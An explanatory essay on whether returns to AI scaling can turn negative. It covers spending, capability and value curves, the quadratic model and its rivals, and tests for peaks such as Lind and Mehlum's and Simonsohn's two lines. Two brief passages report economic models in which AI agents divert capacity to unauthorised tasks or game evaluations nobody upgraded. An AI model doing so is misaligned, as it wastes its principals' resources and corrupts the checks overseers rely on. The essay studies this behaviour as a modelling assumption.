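# Whether returns to scaling AI capability can turn negative beyond a peak

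## What negative returns to AI scaling would mean

AI scaling means spending more on training and running AI models, chiefly on computation ("compute"), to make them more capable. The strongest large language models of 2025 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 did in 2019, according to Merali (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Training costs have also risen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

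The marginal return on that spending is the change in value from one more unit of spending. Some models of AI investment assume that this return eventually turns negative, so that value rises with capability up to an optimum and then falls. The simplest curve with this shape is a quadratic. But people also speak of poor or negative returns when they mean something milder or are describing a different quantity.

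A single news story can combine several of these meanings. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a review of the field that a panel of experts writes every five years. The panel says that developers who rely on scaling can no longer find enough fresh, good-quality data, and that the computing behind the strongest models has become too expensive. It also finds no sign of an economic effect from AI in economy-wide statistics or in firms' returns on investment, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Several of its takeaways concern harm to other people. The story therefore covers the cost of capability, the profit from it so far, and the harm. It does not say that a more capable model is worth less than a weaker one, though a hurried reader could easily think it does.

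### From spending to net value

Spending buys compute, compute produces capability, and capability produces gross value. Net value is gross value minus costs. Each of these relationships has its own curve, and a change in the slope of one need not appear in the next.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI investment affects an economy, models the link from spending to compute in some detail. Money goes into chips and data centres, or into research that improves hardware and software. The simulation multiplies the usable stock of computing by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", so a better training algorithm counts in the same way as extra chips. Software improvements apply to the whole stock at once, while hardware improvements apply only to newly bought machines. Costs rise faster than the rate of expansion because supply chains take time to grow. In addition,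 about 30% of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and waste heat limits how much computing the planet can run. These constraints make further compute more expensive or scarcer, but they don't make having more of it worse than having less.

Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks, as measured by a test or index. It has no natural unit, so whether returns to capability appear to diminish depends partly on how the index is scaled. Stretching or squeezing the scale can make a flattening curve look straight, or even steepening. But no change of scale that preserves the order of scores can turn a rising curve into a falling one, so if value falls as capability rises, the fall is not an artifact of the scale. Instead of test scores, Epoch AI uses the share of work tasks that AI can do, which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute until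 it reaches 100%.

Gross value is the benefit from a level of capability before subtracting costs or harms. Private net value is the share of that benefit a developer or user captures, minus the costs and losses they bear. Social net value is the total benefit to everyone minus the total costs and harms, including those to people outside the transaction.

### Diminishing returns, plateau, peak and dip

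The textbook example of diminishing returns is a factory whose owner hires more workers while the floor space and machines stay the same. Each new worker adds less than the one before but still adds something. If the owner keeps hiring, the workers eventually get in each other's way, and one more lowers the output of the whole factory. Returns are negative only at this later stage, and they become negative because the other inputs are fixed. Someone who predicts the same for AI should be able to name the fixed input. Candidates include training data and the time people have to check and use what a model produces.

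A plateau is a level that value approaches without exceeding it or falling away from it. The heat limit in Epoch AI's simulation produces one. If Q is the stock of computing and C is the limit, usable computing is Q/(Q/C + 1). This equals half of C when Q = C and keeps rising toward C as Q grows, so returns diminish but there is no peak.

A peak is a point beyond which more of the input lowers value, whereas a dip is a range in which value falls before rising again. The two look much the same while value is falling. In the simulation in Brookings' *artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. After full automation, more AI and more physical capital raise wages again, although the effect of extra AI can level off. If the simulation were stopped while wages were falling, their earlier high would look like a peak. Wages are also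 only one group's income, and they can fall while total output grows.

### A peak that comes from cost alone

A small example shows how little it takes to produce a peak in net value. The figures are arbitrary. Let S be spending in billions of dollars, and let gross value, also in billions, be

10 log₁₀(S/0.001).

Gross value is zero when spending is $1 million, and every tenfold increase in spending adds $10 billion. If S is spending in billions of dollars, the marginal gross return is 10/(S ln 10), or about 4.34/S, which shrinks as S grows but never reaches zero. Net value is gross value minus S, so it rises until spending reaches about $4.3 billion, where one more dollar of spending adds only one dollar of gross value.

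| Spending S | Gross value | Net value | Gross return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 29.0 | $4.34 |
| 4.3 | 36.3 | 32.0 | $1.01 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 30.0 | $0.43 |
| 40 | 46.0 | 6.0 | $0.11 |
| 50 | 47.0 | −3.0 | $0.09 |

Marginal returns can be negative while total returns are still positive. At S = 10, the next dollar loses 57 cents, but the programme as a whole is $30 billion ahead. An investor who hears that "returns are negative" at that point should stop adding money but has no reason to regret having started. The total turns negative only at about S = 47. Gross value rises on every line of the table, so the peak in net value comes from diminishing returns plus a cost.

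The stronger claim is that gross value, or social value, falls because of capability itself. One way to tell the two claims apart is to imagine that compute is free. The peak in the example would disappear, since only the cost of S lowers net value there, but a peak caused by capability itself would remain, and people would reach it sooner.

Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If each dollar in the example became thirteen times as effective, net value would rise by about $11 billion at every level of spending. The peak would stay at S = 4.3, but the same spending would buy a more capable model. Falling prices therefore move a peak caused by cost to higher capability, but give no reason for a peak caused by capability itself to move.

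The example also assumes that value grows with the logarithm of spending, which some would dispute. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman accepts that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources that go into it, but he asserts that the socioeconomic value of intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, the exponential would cancel the logarithm and value would be a power of spending. Anything faster than exponential eventually outgrows every power, so net value would have no final peak, and Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The essay gives no measurement for the super-exponential step. The worked example in effect assumes that value is proportional to intelligence, and this different assumption about how capability translates into value fully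 accounts for why it has an optimum at $4.3 billion while Altman's account has none.

Counting other people's gains and losses also moves the peak. If every dollar of spending also did a dollar of harm to outsiders, social net value would peak at about S = 2.2, and raising spending from $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion would benefit the developer but reduce social net value. If outsiders instead received a benefit as large as the developer's gross value, the social peak would be at about S = 8.7, and a developer who stopped at 4.3 would stop too early.

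### Four claims and the evidence for each

Someone who says that scaling has negative returns may be making any of four claims:

- More spending makes models less capable.
- More capable models are worth less to the people who use them.
- The next increment of capability costs its buyer more than it brings in.
- The next increment harms society on balance.

In the worked example, the buyer loses money on every increment beyond $4.3 billion, even though capability and usefulness keep rising. Evidence that further increments lose money therefore doesn't necessarily show that capability or usefulness is falling.

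To show that spending makes models less capable, a researcher would compare models that differ in little besides compute, give them the same test, and find that scores drop as compute rises, by more than chance would explain. Slower improvement is a diminishing return, not a negative one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue for diminishing returns when they say that the marginal capability returns to raw compute shrink so much that even companies that scale exponentially faster than others will end up with little advantage. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in compute now adds about one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. It labels this quantity "ROI", although the estimate measures capability rather than money. A gain of one or two points is still a positive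 return in capability, and whether it repays the investment depends on what customers would pay for it.

Experiments that give different models to comparable people can test whether better models are worth less to users. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of thirteen models or to none, and had experts grade their work out of seven. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' unassisted answers improved by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, improving the drafts of weak models but making those of the strongest worse.

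The quality of the assisted work stayed flat as models improved, which is a plateau rather than a case of capability destroying value. People also kept getting faster. Across all the tasks, each year of progress in models cut the time they took by about 8%. The effect of compute alone is less certain. The estimate is about 6% less time per tenfold increase, and the data cannot rule out zero. Participants worked through a chat window with few tools, so the plateau in quality may not carry over to systems that do a whole job by themselves. It also does not hold for every kind of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators that ten times the compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

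*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why value to users can lag behind capability without falling. In its model, users learn by experience which tasks they can safely give to an AI system with uneven abilities. If an upgrade mostly improves performance on tasks they never try, they miss most of the gain. What they have already learned stays useful, on the assumption that no ability gets worse in the upgrade. Anyone arguing that greater capability can leave users worse off would have to challenge that assumption and explain why disappointed users do not go back to the older model. The developer may have withdrawn it, or users may be unable to tell that the new one serves them worse.

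The next increment of scaling loses money if it adds more cost than revenue for a specified buyer over the life of what the money bought. A company's overall profit or loss is weak evidence of this. A company can be losing money overall because it hasn't yet recovered its early outlays, even though its next model pays for itself. It can also be profitable overall while wasting the next billion it spends, as at S = 10 in the example. The AI100 panel's remark about AI not paying its way, which Constantin reports, concerns the total so far, so it doesn't establish whether the next increment would lose money.

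If the marginal return to scaling is negative and investors notice, spending should slow without outside intervention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may sharply reduce investments that fail to generate revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute and make progress depend more on better algorithms. Harm to society does not slow spending in the same way, because the people who decide how much to spend do not bear all of it.

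Social harm is also the hardest of the four claims to establish, since it requires measuring benefits and damage to everyone on one scale. Economists attempt this with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the damage it does. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses one called DICE-AI to study a harm that an AI developer's accounts would largely leave out. In the purely economic part of the analysis, the best share of output to invest in AI first declines, as new ideas become harder to find, and later rises as automation spreads. The early decline is part of the most profitable path for the simulated economy. Returns are diminishing but still positive, so the falling share is not evidence against investing in AI.

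Private and social returns can diverge in either direction. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares what firms invest in capability with what a planner would choose. A firm with a better model takes some customers from rivals, which benefits the firm but not society. Customers who switch from a free open-weight model also benefit, and no proprietary rival loses when they do. Under the paper's standard assumptions about demand and pricing, the direct effect is that firms invest too little. They can invest too much only if profit margins are higher than those assumptions imply, or through strategic responses among rivals. An optional setting in Epoch AI's simulation also points to underinvestment, because investors ignore some of the benefit their research brings to others. But the planner in the depreciation paper counts only profits, customers' benefits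 and the cost of compute. It leaves out pollution, fraud and accidents that harm third parties, and a case for social harm would have to rest on losses of that kind.

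## The quadratic model of capability and value, and its rivals

The simplest formula in which value rises with capability and later falls is

V(C) = aC − bC²,

where V is value, C is capability, and a and b are positive constants. The first term adds a units of value for every unit of capability. The second subtracts a loss that grows with the square of capability, so it hardly matters at first but eventually outweighs the gain. V can stand for gross value, private net value or social net value, and anyone who uses the formula has to say which.

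The marginal return is the slope of the curve, a − 2bC. It starts at a, falls by 2b with each unit of capability, and reaches zero at C = a/(2b). Value peaks there because the slope is positive before that point and negative after it. Substituting C = a/(2b) into aC − bC² gives a maximum value of a²/(2b) − a²/(4b) = a²/(4b). Since aC − bC² equals C(a − bC), value returns to zero at C = a/b, twice the optimal capability.

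With a = 12 and b = 1 the formula becomes V = 12C − C²:

| Capability C | Value V | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 27 | −6 |
| 12 | 0 | −12 |
| 15 | −45 | −18 |

If each unit of capability also costs 4, net value is 12C − C² − 4C, or 8C − C², which peaks at C = 4 with a net value of 16. (In general, a cost of c per unit moves the optimum from a/(2b) to (a − c)/(2b).) Gross value is still rising at C = 4, but a buyer would stop there because going on to 6 would add 4 units of gross value and cost 8. With no cost, the buyer would stop at 6, because gross value falls beyond that point. So when V is gross value, the quadratic is a version of the stronger claim that capability itself eventually lowers value.

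### Why modellers choose it, and what it assumes

The quadratic model's marginal return is a straight line, so finding the optimum takes one division, and the effect of changing a or b is obvious.

It also approximates any ordinary smooth peak. At a peak C* the slope is zero, so by Taylor's theorem the curve nearby is roughly

V(C) ≈ V(C*) + ½V″(C*)(C − C*)²,

where V″, the rate at which the slope changes, is negative. This is a quadratic, and it works well close to C*. Take the spending example from the previous section, where net value was 10 log₁₀(S/0.001) − S, in billions of dollars, and peaked at about S = 4.3. The approximation is 32.0 − 0.115(S − 4.34)². At S = 5 it is right to within 0.01. At S = 10 it gives 28.4 where the true figure is 30.0, and at S = 40 it gives a loss of 114 when the programme is in fact still 6 ahead. Taylor's theorem also takes the peak as given. It offers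 no reason to expect one, and a quadratic fitted to a curve that merely flattens can produce a false peak.

Anyone who uses aC − bC² with b positive has therefore already assumed a peak. Data can help locate it, but for a fixed positive a, making b smaller only moves the peak to a higher C. With a = 12 and b = 0.001, for example, the peak is at C = 6,000.

The decline also has to mirror the rise. Value is 27 at both C = 3 and C = 9, three units either side of the optimum. This symmetry is hard to justify for AI. The processes that make a stronger model more useful are different from those that might make it harmful, so value need not fall at the same rate it rose.

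Finally, losses in the quadratic model grow without limit. In the worked example, V is −160 at C = 20 and −8,800 at C = 100. This is implausible for a private buyer. If buyers could keep using the best earlier model at no cost, value would stay at 36 for every C above 6, and the peak would turn into a plateau. Outsiders can't protect themselves this way, because they don't choose which model other people run, but the amount they can lose is also finite.

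### Where published AI models put the curvature

The quadratic is a generic form that is not based on any particular theory of AI. Several published models of AI contain a squared term, but the squared variable is something other than capability. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models the productivity of AI as aX − bX², where X is how widely a firm deploys AI and capability enters only through the coefficient a.

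*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a quadratic in the number of tokens sold (the small pieces of text that a language model produces). The more tokens the firm sells, the less it can charge for each, so past some quantity extra sales reduce revenue. The same would be true of a monopolist selling any product. A better language model lets the firm charge more, which raises the best quantity to sell.

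*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) puts the quadratic term in the cost of installing AI. Firms install computing capacity A at a cost of κA²/2, where κ is a positive constant, and assign it to AI agents. The agents use some of it for useful work and divert the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Diversion across the whole economy raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

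In this model, an owner installs capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the present value of the dividends it will bring. The condition is κA = βc₁μ, where β is a discount factor, c₁ is current consumption and μ is the extra dividend as a share of output. Since μ is always positive, only the installation cost makes the owner stop.

In the one-sector version of the model, owners install too much because they take wages and the common risk as given. When all firms expand together, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more. Their expansion also makes a common loss more likely, which encourages further diversion because the loss cuts the firm's income but not the agent's reward for the unauthorised task. In Pinter's numerical example, owners choose A = 1, while human welfare is highest at about A = 0.86.

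Both optima in the example are peaks caused by cost, so 0.86 is not the point where AI starts to do more harm than good. Even at A = 1, the marginal social benefit of capacity, after counting the added risk, is about 0.141, which is positive but smaller than the marginal installation cost of 0.200.

The model does allow output to fall if one more unit of capacity leads agents to divert more than one extra unit, because less capacity would then remain for useful work. The feedback between diversion and risk would cause this fall, and the squared term would play no part. The overinvestment result is also not fully general, because in Pinter's two-sector example the market installs too little AI in one sector.

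Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, leave the shape of the curve open. Their developer chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best performance that the current phase of the technology allows. Customers will pay θx^λ for it, and reaching it takes kx^(1+α) units of energy, where α is zero or more. If energy costs c per unit, profit is

θx^λ − ckx^(1+α).

Setting the slope to zero gives

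x = [θλ / ((1+α)ck)]^(1/(1+α−λ)).

The turning point is a maximum only if λ is smaller than 1 + α, so that energy needs rise faster with capability than customers' willingness to pay does. In that case, if the formula gives a number above 1, the developer stops at 1. If λ is larger than 1 + α, it is a minimum, and the developer does best either at the frontier or by building nothing.

With λ = 1 and α = 1, profit is θx − ckx², the quadratic model again. Value is linear in capability, and the squared term is entirely the cost of energy. If θ = 10 and ck = 10, the developer stops at x = 0.5, and if the price of energy halves, the developer goes all the way to x = 1. If instead λ = 2, α = 0.5 and ck = 6, with θ still at 10, profit is slightly negative at first, reaches its lowest point near x = 0.2, and then climbs to 4 at the frontier. Whether the developer has an optimum short of the frontier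 therefore depends on how the exponents on value and energy cost compare, and on the price of energy. Knowing whether returns to capability are increasing or diminishing isn't enough. With λ = 1.2 and α = 0.5, each gain in capability is worth more to customers than the last, but the developer can still stop short of the frontier.

In the full model, energy comes from a limited supply of cheap renewable power and, beyond that, from more expensive fossil power. A developer may therefore stop at exactly the capability that the renewable supply can run, even when λ is the larger exponent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also puts curvature on the cost side, with a cost of buying compute that rises at an increasing rate.

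Some models do have a peak in AI itself, though not a quadratic one. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) assumes a productivity function in which, beyond some intensity of AI use, further use reduces what people can do, through lost skills and displaced attention. The model therefore isn't evidence for this decline, which depends on how much people use AI rather than how capable the AI is. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that as an AI agent becomes more capable, the welfare of the person it works for rises up to a threshold and may fall just above it, if the agent has become able to game an evaluation that nobody has upgraded. The conjecture covers only a range near the threshold, so welfare could rise again at higher capability.

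*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which the peak follows from the model's assumptions. More accurate AI first improves people's decisions, but past some level of accuracy, the harm from eroding general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. This decline depends on how strongly people's own effort responds to AI and on an assumption about complementarity. The paper argues that because the claim is conditional, researchers can calibrate it and could falsify it. The quadratic model alone offers much less to test because it includes no cause for the decline.

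### Rival curves

Suppose someone has measured value at only two levels of capability and found 27 at C = 3 and 36 at C = 6. The quadratic 12C − C² and the four other curves in this table all pass through both points.

| Curve | Formula | Value at C = 12 | At C = 24 | At C = 48 | Behaviour at high C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 12C − C² | 0 | −288 | −1,728 | Falls without limit, ever faster |
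| Logarithmic | 27 + 9 log₂(C/3) | 45 | 54 | 63 | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| Power law | 27(C/3)^0.415 | 48 | 64 | 85 | Rises without limit |
| Sigmoid | 40/(1 + e^(−0.489(C − 1.5))) | 39.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | Approaches 40 |
| Fall then recovery | 12.36C − 1.18C² + 0.02C³ | 13 | −107 | 86 | Rises without limit after a trough near C = 33 |

On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, here 9. On a power law, aC^p, each doubling multiplies value by the same factor, here 4/3. A power law has diminishing returns if p is between 0 and 1 and increasing returns if p is above 1, but value never falls as capability grows if a and p are positive.

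The sigmoid has the general formula M/(1 + e^(−s(C − m))). It steepens until C = m, where value is half the ceiling M, and flattens afterwards. It can be confused with the quadratic model because a quadratic expression can generate it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard equation for growth that runs into a limit, in which a quantity A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K. This rate has the form aA − bA², but it describes how fast A is changing, so when it falls to zero, A stops growing and stays at K. Readers who see this expression in a paper about AI should check whether it stands for a level or a rate of growth, since it implies a peak in the level only in the first case.

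The last curve is a quadratic with a small cubic term. Like the quadratic, it peaks near C = 6.2, and an observer whose data stopped at C = 24 would be confident that the decline was permanent. By C = 48, however, value is more than twice its height at the peak. In general, aC − bC² + gC³, with all three constants positive, falls and then recovers whenever b² > 3ag. In Choi's published model, which is derived differently, a firm's value also falls and then recovers as capability rises if security breaches are costly enough.

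Hao and Merrill derive a whole family of value curves from one assumption about customers. Each customer starts paying for a model once its quality q reaches a personal threshold, and the thresholds follow a power law. The price the firm can charge then rises in proportion to

(1 − q^(−γ))/γ.

The parameter γ controls how fast returns diminish. When γ is positive, the curve levels off at 1/γ. As γ approaches zero, the curve becomes ln q. For γ between −1 and 0 it grows as a power law, and at γ = −1 it is a straight line. None of these curves has a peak, because better quality never makes a paying customer leave. If there is an optimum, it comes from the cost of training and running larger models.

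The choice of curve still strongly affects how much investment is justified. Hao and Merrill assume training compute is growing fivefold a year. They calculate that, for a monopolist with enough training data, the logarithmic curve would justify growth of at most about 4.1-fold a year, while the straight line would justify up to about 7.6-fold. The current pace would maximize profit if γ were about −0.77, which gives a nearly straight line. Because fivefold growth would already be too fast under the logarithmic curve, evidence of overspending wouldn't favour the quadratic over it.

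### What survives a change of scale

All these formulas depend on the scale used to measure capability, and capability has no natural unit. Ord illustrates the problem with chess. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

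A peak, by contrast, survives any relabelling of capability scores that preserves their order. Let g be any strictly increasing function, so that a system with score C gets the new score u = g(C), and let W(u) be value as a function of the new score. Suppose that V rises up to C* and falls beyond it. If two systems have new scores u₁ < u₂ ≤ g(C*), then their old scores satisfy C₁ < C₂ ≤ C* because g preserves order, and therefore V(C₁) < V(C₂). Relabelling a system doesn't change its value, so W(u₁) < W(u₂), and W rises up to g(C*). The same steps for two systems above the peak show that W falls beyond g(C*). W therefore peaks at g(C*), at the same height as V.

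Other features of the curve do change. Take V = 12C − C² and relabel capability by its logarithm, u = ln C. The curve becomes

W(u) = 12e^u − e^(2u).

Value still peaks at 36, but at ln 6 (about 1.79) on the new scale instead of 6. The formula is no longer quadratic, and the decline no longer mirrors the rise. Returns also no longer diminish from the start. The second derivative is 4e^u(3 − e^u), which is positive whenever C is below 3, so over that range each step up the new scale adds more value than the one before.

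Value remains quadratic only if the relabelling shifts the scale or stretches it evenly, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. If V is 36 − (C − 6)² and W, the same value written in terms of the new score u, is also quadratic, then W must have the same maximum, so it is 36 − r(u − u*)² for some positive r. Since V and W are equal for every system, u − u* is proportional to C − 6, and the new score is a multiple of the old one plus a constant. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines a capability index that is fixed up to this kind of change, so a quadratic would at least be meaningful on that index. On a scale that only ranks systems, it is meaningful to claim that value has a peak, but not that it is quadratic in capability.

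The proof requires both scales to rank systems in the same order and to give different systems different scores. If every strong system scores 100% on a test, any decline in value among those systems happens at a single score. Different indices can also rank systems in different orders, and Ord points out that there is no agreed way to weigh different abilities into one ranking. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name two common measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon (roughly, the longest task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would need), both of which they say have flaws. They also distinguish "narrow" capability at AI research from "broad" capability at economically valuable tasks, and a system could improve a lot in the first but only a little in the second.

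Suppose a new model is better than its predecessor at research but worse at ordinary office work, and customers value it less. Value appears to fall as capability rises if the capability index gives enough weight to research to rank the new model higher, but not if the index favours office work and ranks it lower. No increasing relabelling connects the two indices, so the proof doesn't apply, and anyone who claims to have found a peak has to specify the ranking they used. An index that ranked systems by their gross value could never show a peak in gross value, though social net value could still peak on that index if the systems at the top did enough harm to outsiders.

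## How to test for a peak in the data

Evidence for a peak has to cover both of its sides, so a curve that merely bends, or one disappointing model, isn't enough. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the input and the outcome before looking at results, including which capability index to use and whose value to count.
2. Collect observations well below and well above the supposed peak.
3. Fit rival curves, including some that never fall.
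4. Test whether the slope is positive on the low side and negative on the high side.
5. Put an interval around the turning point and check that all of it lies inside the range of the data.

An analyst who skips the first step can try several indices and several outcomes until some pair shows a decline. With twenty unrelated pairs and the usual 5% threshold, about one will show a statistically significant decline by chance.

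The second step depends on how many models lie beyond the supposed peak. Merali's experiment with office professionals covered only thirteen models. If two of them lay past a peak, recruiting hundreds more participants would make the estimates for those two more precise, but it wouldn't show whether capability or some other shared trait made them less useful.

Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent models, since models from one developer share data, code and staff. *Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution* (2026), a study of how semiconductor designs descend from earlier ones, gives an example from outside AI. One of its slopes has a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true slope were zero) of 0.027 when the calculation groups related designs one way, and 0.252 when it groups them by family. The paper also fits a quadratic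 that turns at 4.09 on the input scale, beyond the last observation, so the curve rises through all the data despite its squared term.

### A false peak from a curve that always rises

The function y = 1 − e^(−x) has slope e^(−x), which is always positive, so y keeps rising toward a plateau at 1. Suppose an analyst sees only the values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and fits a quadratic by least squares, which means choosing the quadratic with the smallest sum of squared errors.

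The arithmetic is easiest with t = x − 2, which runs from −2 to 2. The average of t² is 2, and the coefficients are

linear: Σty / Σt² = 2.2815 / 10 = 0.2281

squared: Σ(t² − 2)y / Σ(t² − 2)² = −1.3483 / 14 = −0.0963.

The mean of y is 0.6857, so the fitted curve is 0.6857 + 0.2281t − 0.0963(t² − 2). In terms of x, this is about 0.037 + 0.613x − 0.0963x².

| x | y | Fitted quadratic | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
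| 0 | 0.000 | 0.037 | −0.037 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.554 | +0.078 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.878 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 1.010 | −0.060 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.949 | +0.032 |

The squared misses add up to 0.0123 and the squared deviations of y from its mean add up to 0.6627, so the quadratic explains 1 − 0.0123/0.6627, or about 98%, of the variance. Its slope is 0.2281 − 0.1926t, which reaches zero at t = 1.18, or x = 3.18, well inside the range of the data. The squared term is statistically significant (p = 0.044).

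The simplest slope check is to compare neighbouring points beyond the supposed peak. The quadratic falls by 0.061 from x = 3 to x = 4, but y rises by 0.031. The fitted slope at x = 4 is −0.157, while the true slope is +0.018. One more observation at x = 6 would also show the error, because the quadratic predicts 0.25 there and the actual value is 0.998.

Goodness of fit would not have helped here. A logarithmic curve, a + b ln(1 + x), explains only about 94% of the variance in the same five points, so an analyst who picked the closer fit would choose the quadratic, even though the logarithmic curve correctly shows y never falling. The curve M(1 − e^(−kx)) fits perfectly, but an analyst would find that out only by including a curve with a plateau among the candidates. It is better to compare how well the curves predict models left out of the fit, especially the most capable ones.

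### Why a significant squared term is not enough

A negative squared term means that the fitted curve bends downward as x grows, as logarithmic curves and curves that level off also do. A statistically significant term makes a straight line implausible, but a straight line is rarely the most plausible alternative to a peak.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reexamines a psychology paper which reported that people are most creative at moderate levels of AI use. The finding was based partly on a survey of 188 workers, whose supervisors rated their creativity. When a quadratic was fitted to the survey data, both the linear and the squared terms were significant. But 38% of the workers rated their AI use between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than 10% rated it between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the light users and then flattened. A quadratic can't rise steeply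 and then stay flat, so the fitted curve turned down among heavy users. When Simonsohn dropped the light users and refitted the curve, the decline among heavy users disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

The same thing can easily happen with AI capability. If usefulness rose quickly across early models and more slowly across later ones, a fitted quadratic may slope downward for the latest models mainly because of the steep rise years earlier.

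### Lind and Mehlum's test of both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, replace the question about the squared term with one about the slopes at the two ends of the data. For an inverted U fitted as α + βx + γx², with data running from x_l to x_h, the claim is

β + 2γx_l > 0 and β + 2γx_h < 0.

The null hypothesis is that the slope is not positive at the low end of the range, not negative at the high end, or both. The analyst runs an ordinary one-sided t-test at each end and accepts the peak at the 5% level only if both tests reject at 5%.

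An equivalent check is whether a confidence interval for the turning point, −β/(2γ), lies entirely within the range of the data. A test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval. Because the turning point is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, its uncertainty is often lopsided. Fieller's method allows for this, while the more common delta method assumes a symmetric interval and is reliable only in large samples.

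Lind and Mehlum's 2007 working version applies this test to an old claim in economics that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In data on 29 countries, the coefficients on log income and its square have absolute t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, which would satisfy most researchers. The slope at the rich end is much less certain, with a t-value of 1.85 and a p-value of about 0.03, but the hump still passes the test. The estimated peak is at 8.60 on the log scale (90% interval 7.44 to 9.58), or roughly $5,400 per person (about $1,700 to $14,500), so the peak's location is very uncertain.

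In the false-peak example, the test correctly shows too little evidence to claim a peak. The slope at x = 0 is 0.613 with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.087, which is clearly positive. At x = 4 the slope is −0.157 with the same standard error, so t is −1.80. With five points and three fitted coefficients, t would have to be below −2.92 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.11. Fieller's interval for the turning point runs from 2.6 to 5.3, which extends past the end of the data.

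That success depends on having few data points. Suppose the analyst samples the same rising curve between 0 and 4 at 41 evenly spaced points instead of five. The quadratic now peaks at 3.11, and its slope at x = 4 is −0.160 with a standard error of 0.020. The t-value is −7.9, so the test confirms a peak that doesn't exist. More data makes the error worse because the test treats the quadratic's deviations from the data as random noise, when they are systematic and show that the quadratic has the wrong shape.

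Simonsohn (2017) makes this objection more generally in *Two-lines*, arguing that tests of this kind are valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. Strictly, Lind and Mehlum also allow other formulas, such as one with 1/x in place of x², as long as the curve has at most one turning point in the range. Their test protects well against a turning point too close to the edge of the data, but it can't protect against a misspecified curve, so the analyst still has to choose the right formula.

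### Simonsohn's two lines

*Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) proposes a way to test for an inverted U without fitting a quadratic. The analyst splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a straight line to each side. An inverted U requires a significant positive slope below the breakpoint and a significant negative slope above it. The data don't have to follow a straight line on either side, because each line only estimates the average slope over its range. A curve that always rises has a positive average slope over any range.

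Splitting the five points from the false-peak example at x = 2, and counting that point in both parts, gives slopes of 0.43 and 0.06. Both are positive, so there's no peak. Sampling the curve at 41 points, or at a million, would not change that.

Choosing the breakpoint is the delicate part. Simonsohn's code for the test, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, does it as follows:

- It fits a flexible smooth curve and finds the highest point within the middle 80% of the data.
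- It marks the nearby region where the smooth curve is within about one standard error of that height, and fits two trial lines that break in the middle of the region.
- It moves the break toward the side with the stronger trial line, which gives the weaker line more data.

Simonsohn calls the last step "Robin Hood". For example, if the trial lines have test statistics of 9 and 3, the break moves to the point a quarter of the way through the observations in the flat region. In the survey of AI use and creativity, this procedure gives no significant reversal (p = 0.81).

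The two-line test initially gave about 20% false positives in a case where one part of the data was much noisier than the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise. The lines also have to be free to jump at the break, because forcing them to meet can bring back a high rate of false positives.

A significant reversal doesn't show that value keeps falling after the peak. The upper line averages over all the data above the break, so it can slope downward even if value falls and then partly recovers. If only a few models lie above the break, the test will usually miss a real decline, so failing to find a peak is weak evidence of a plateau.

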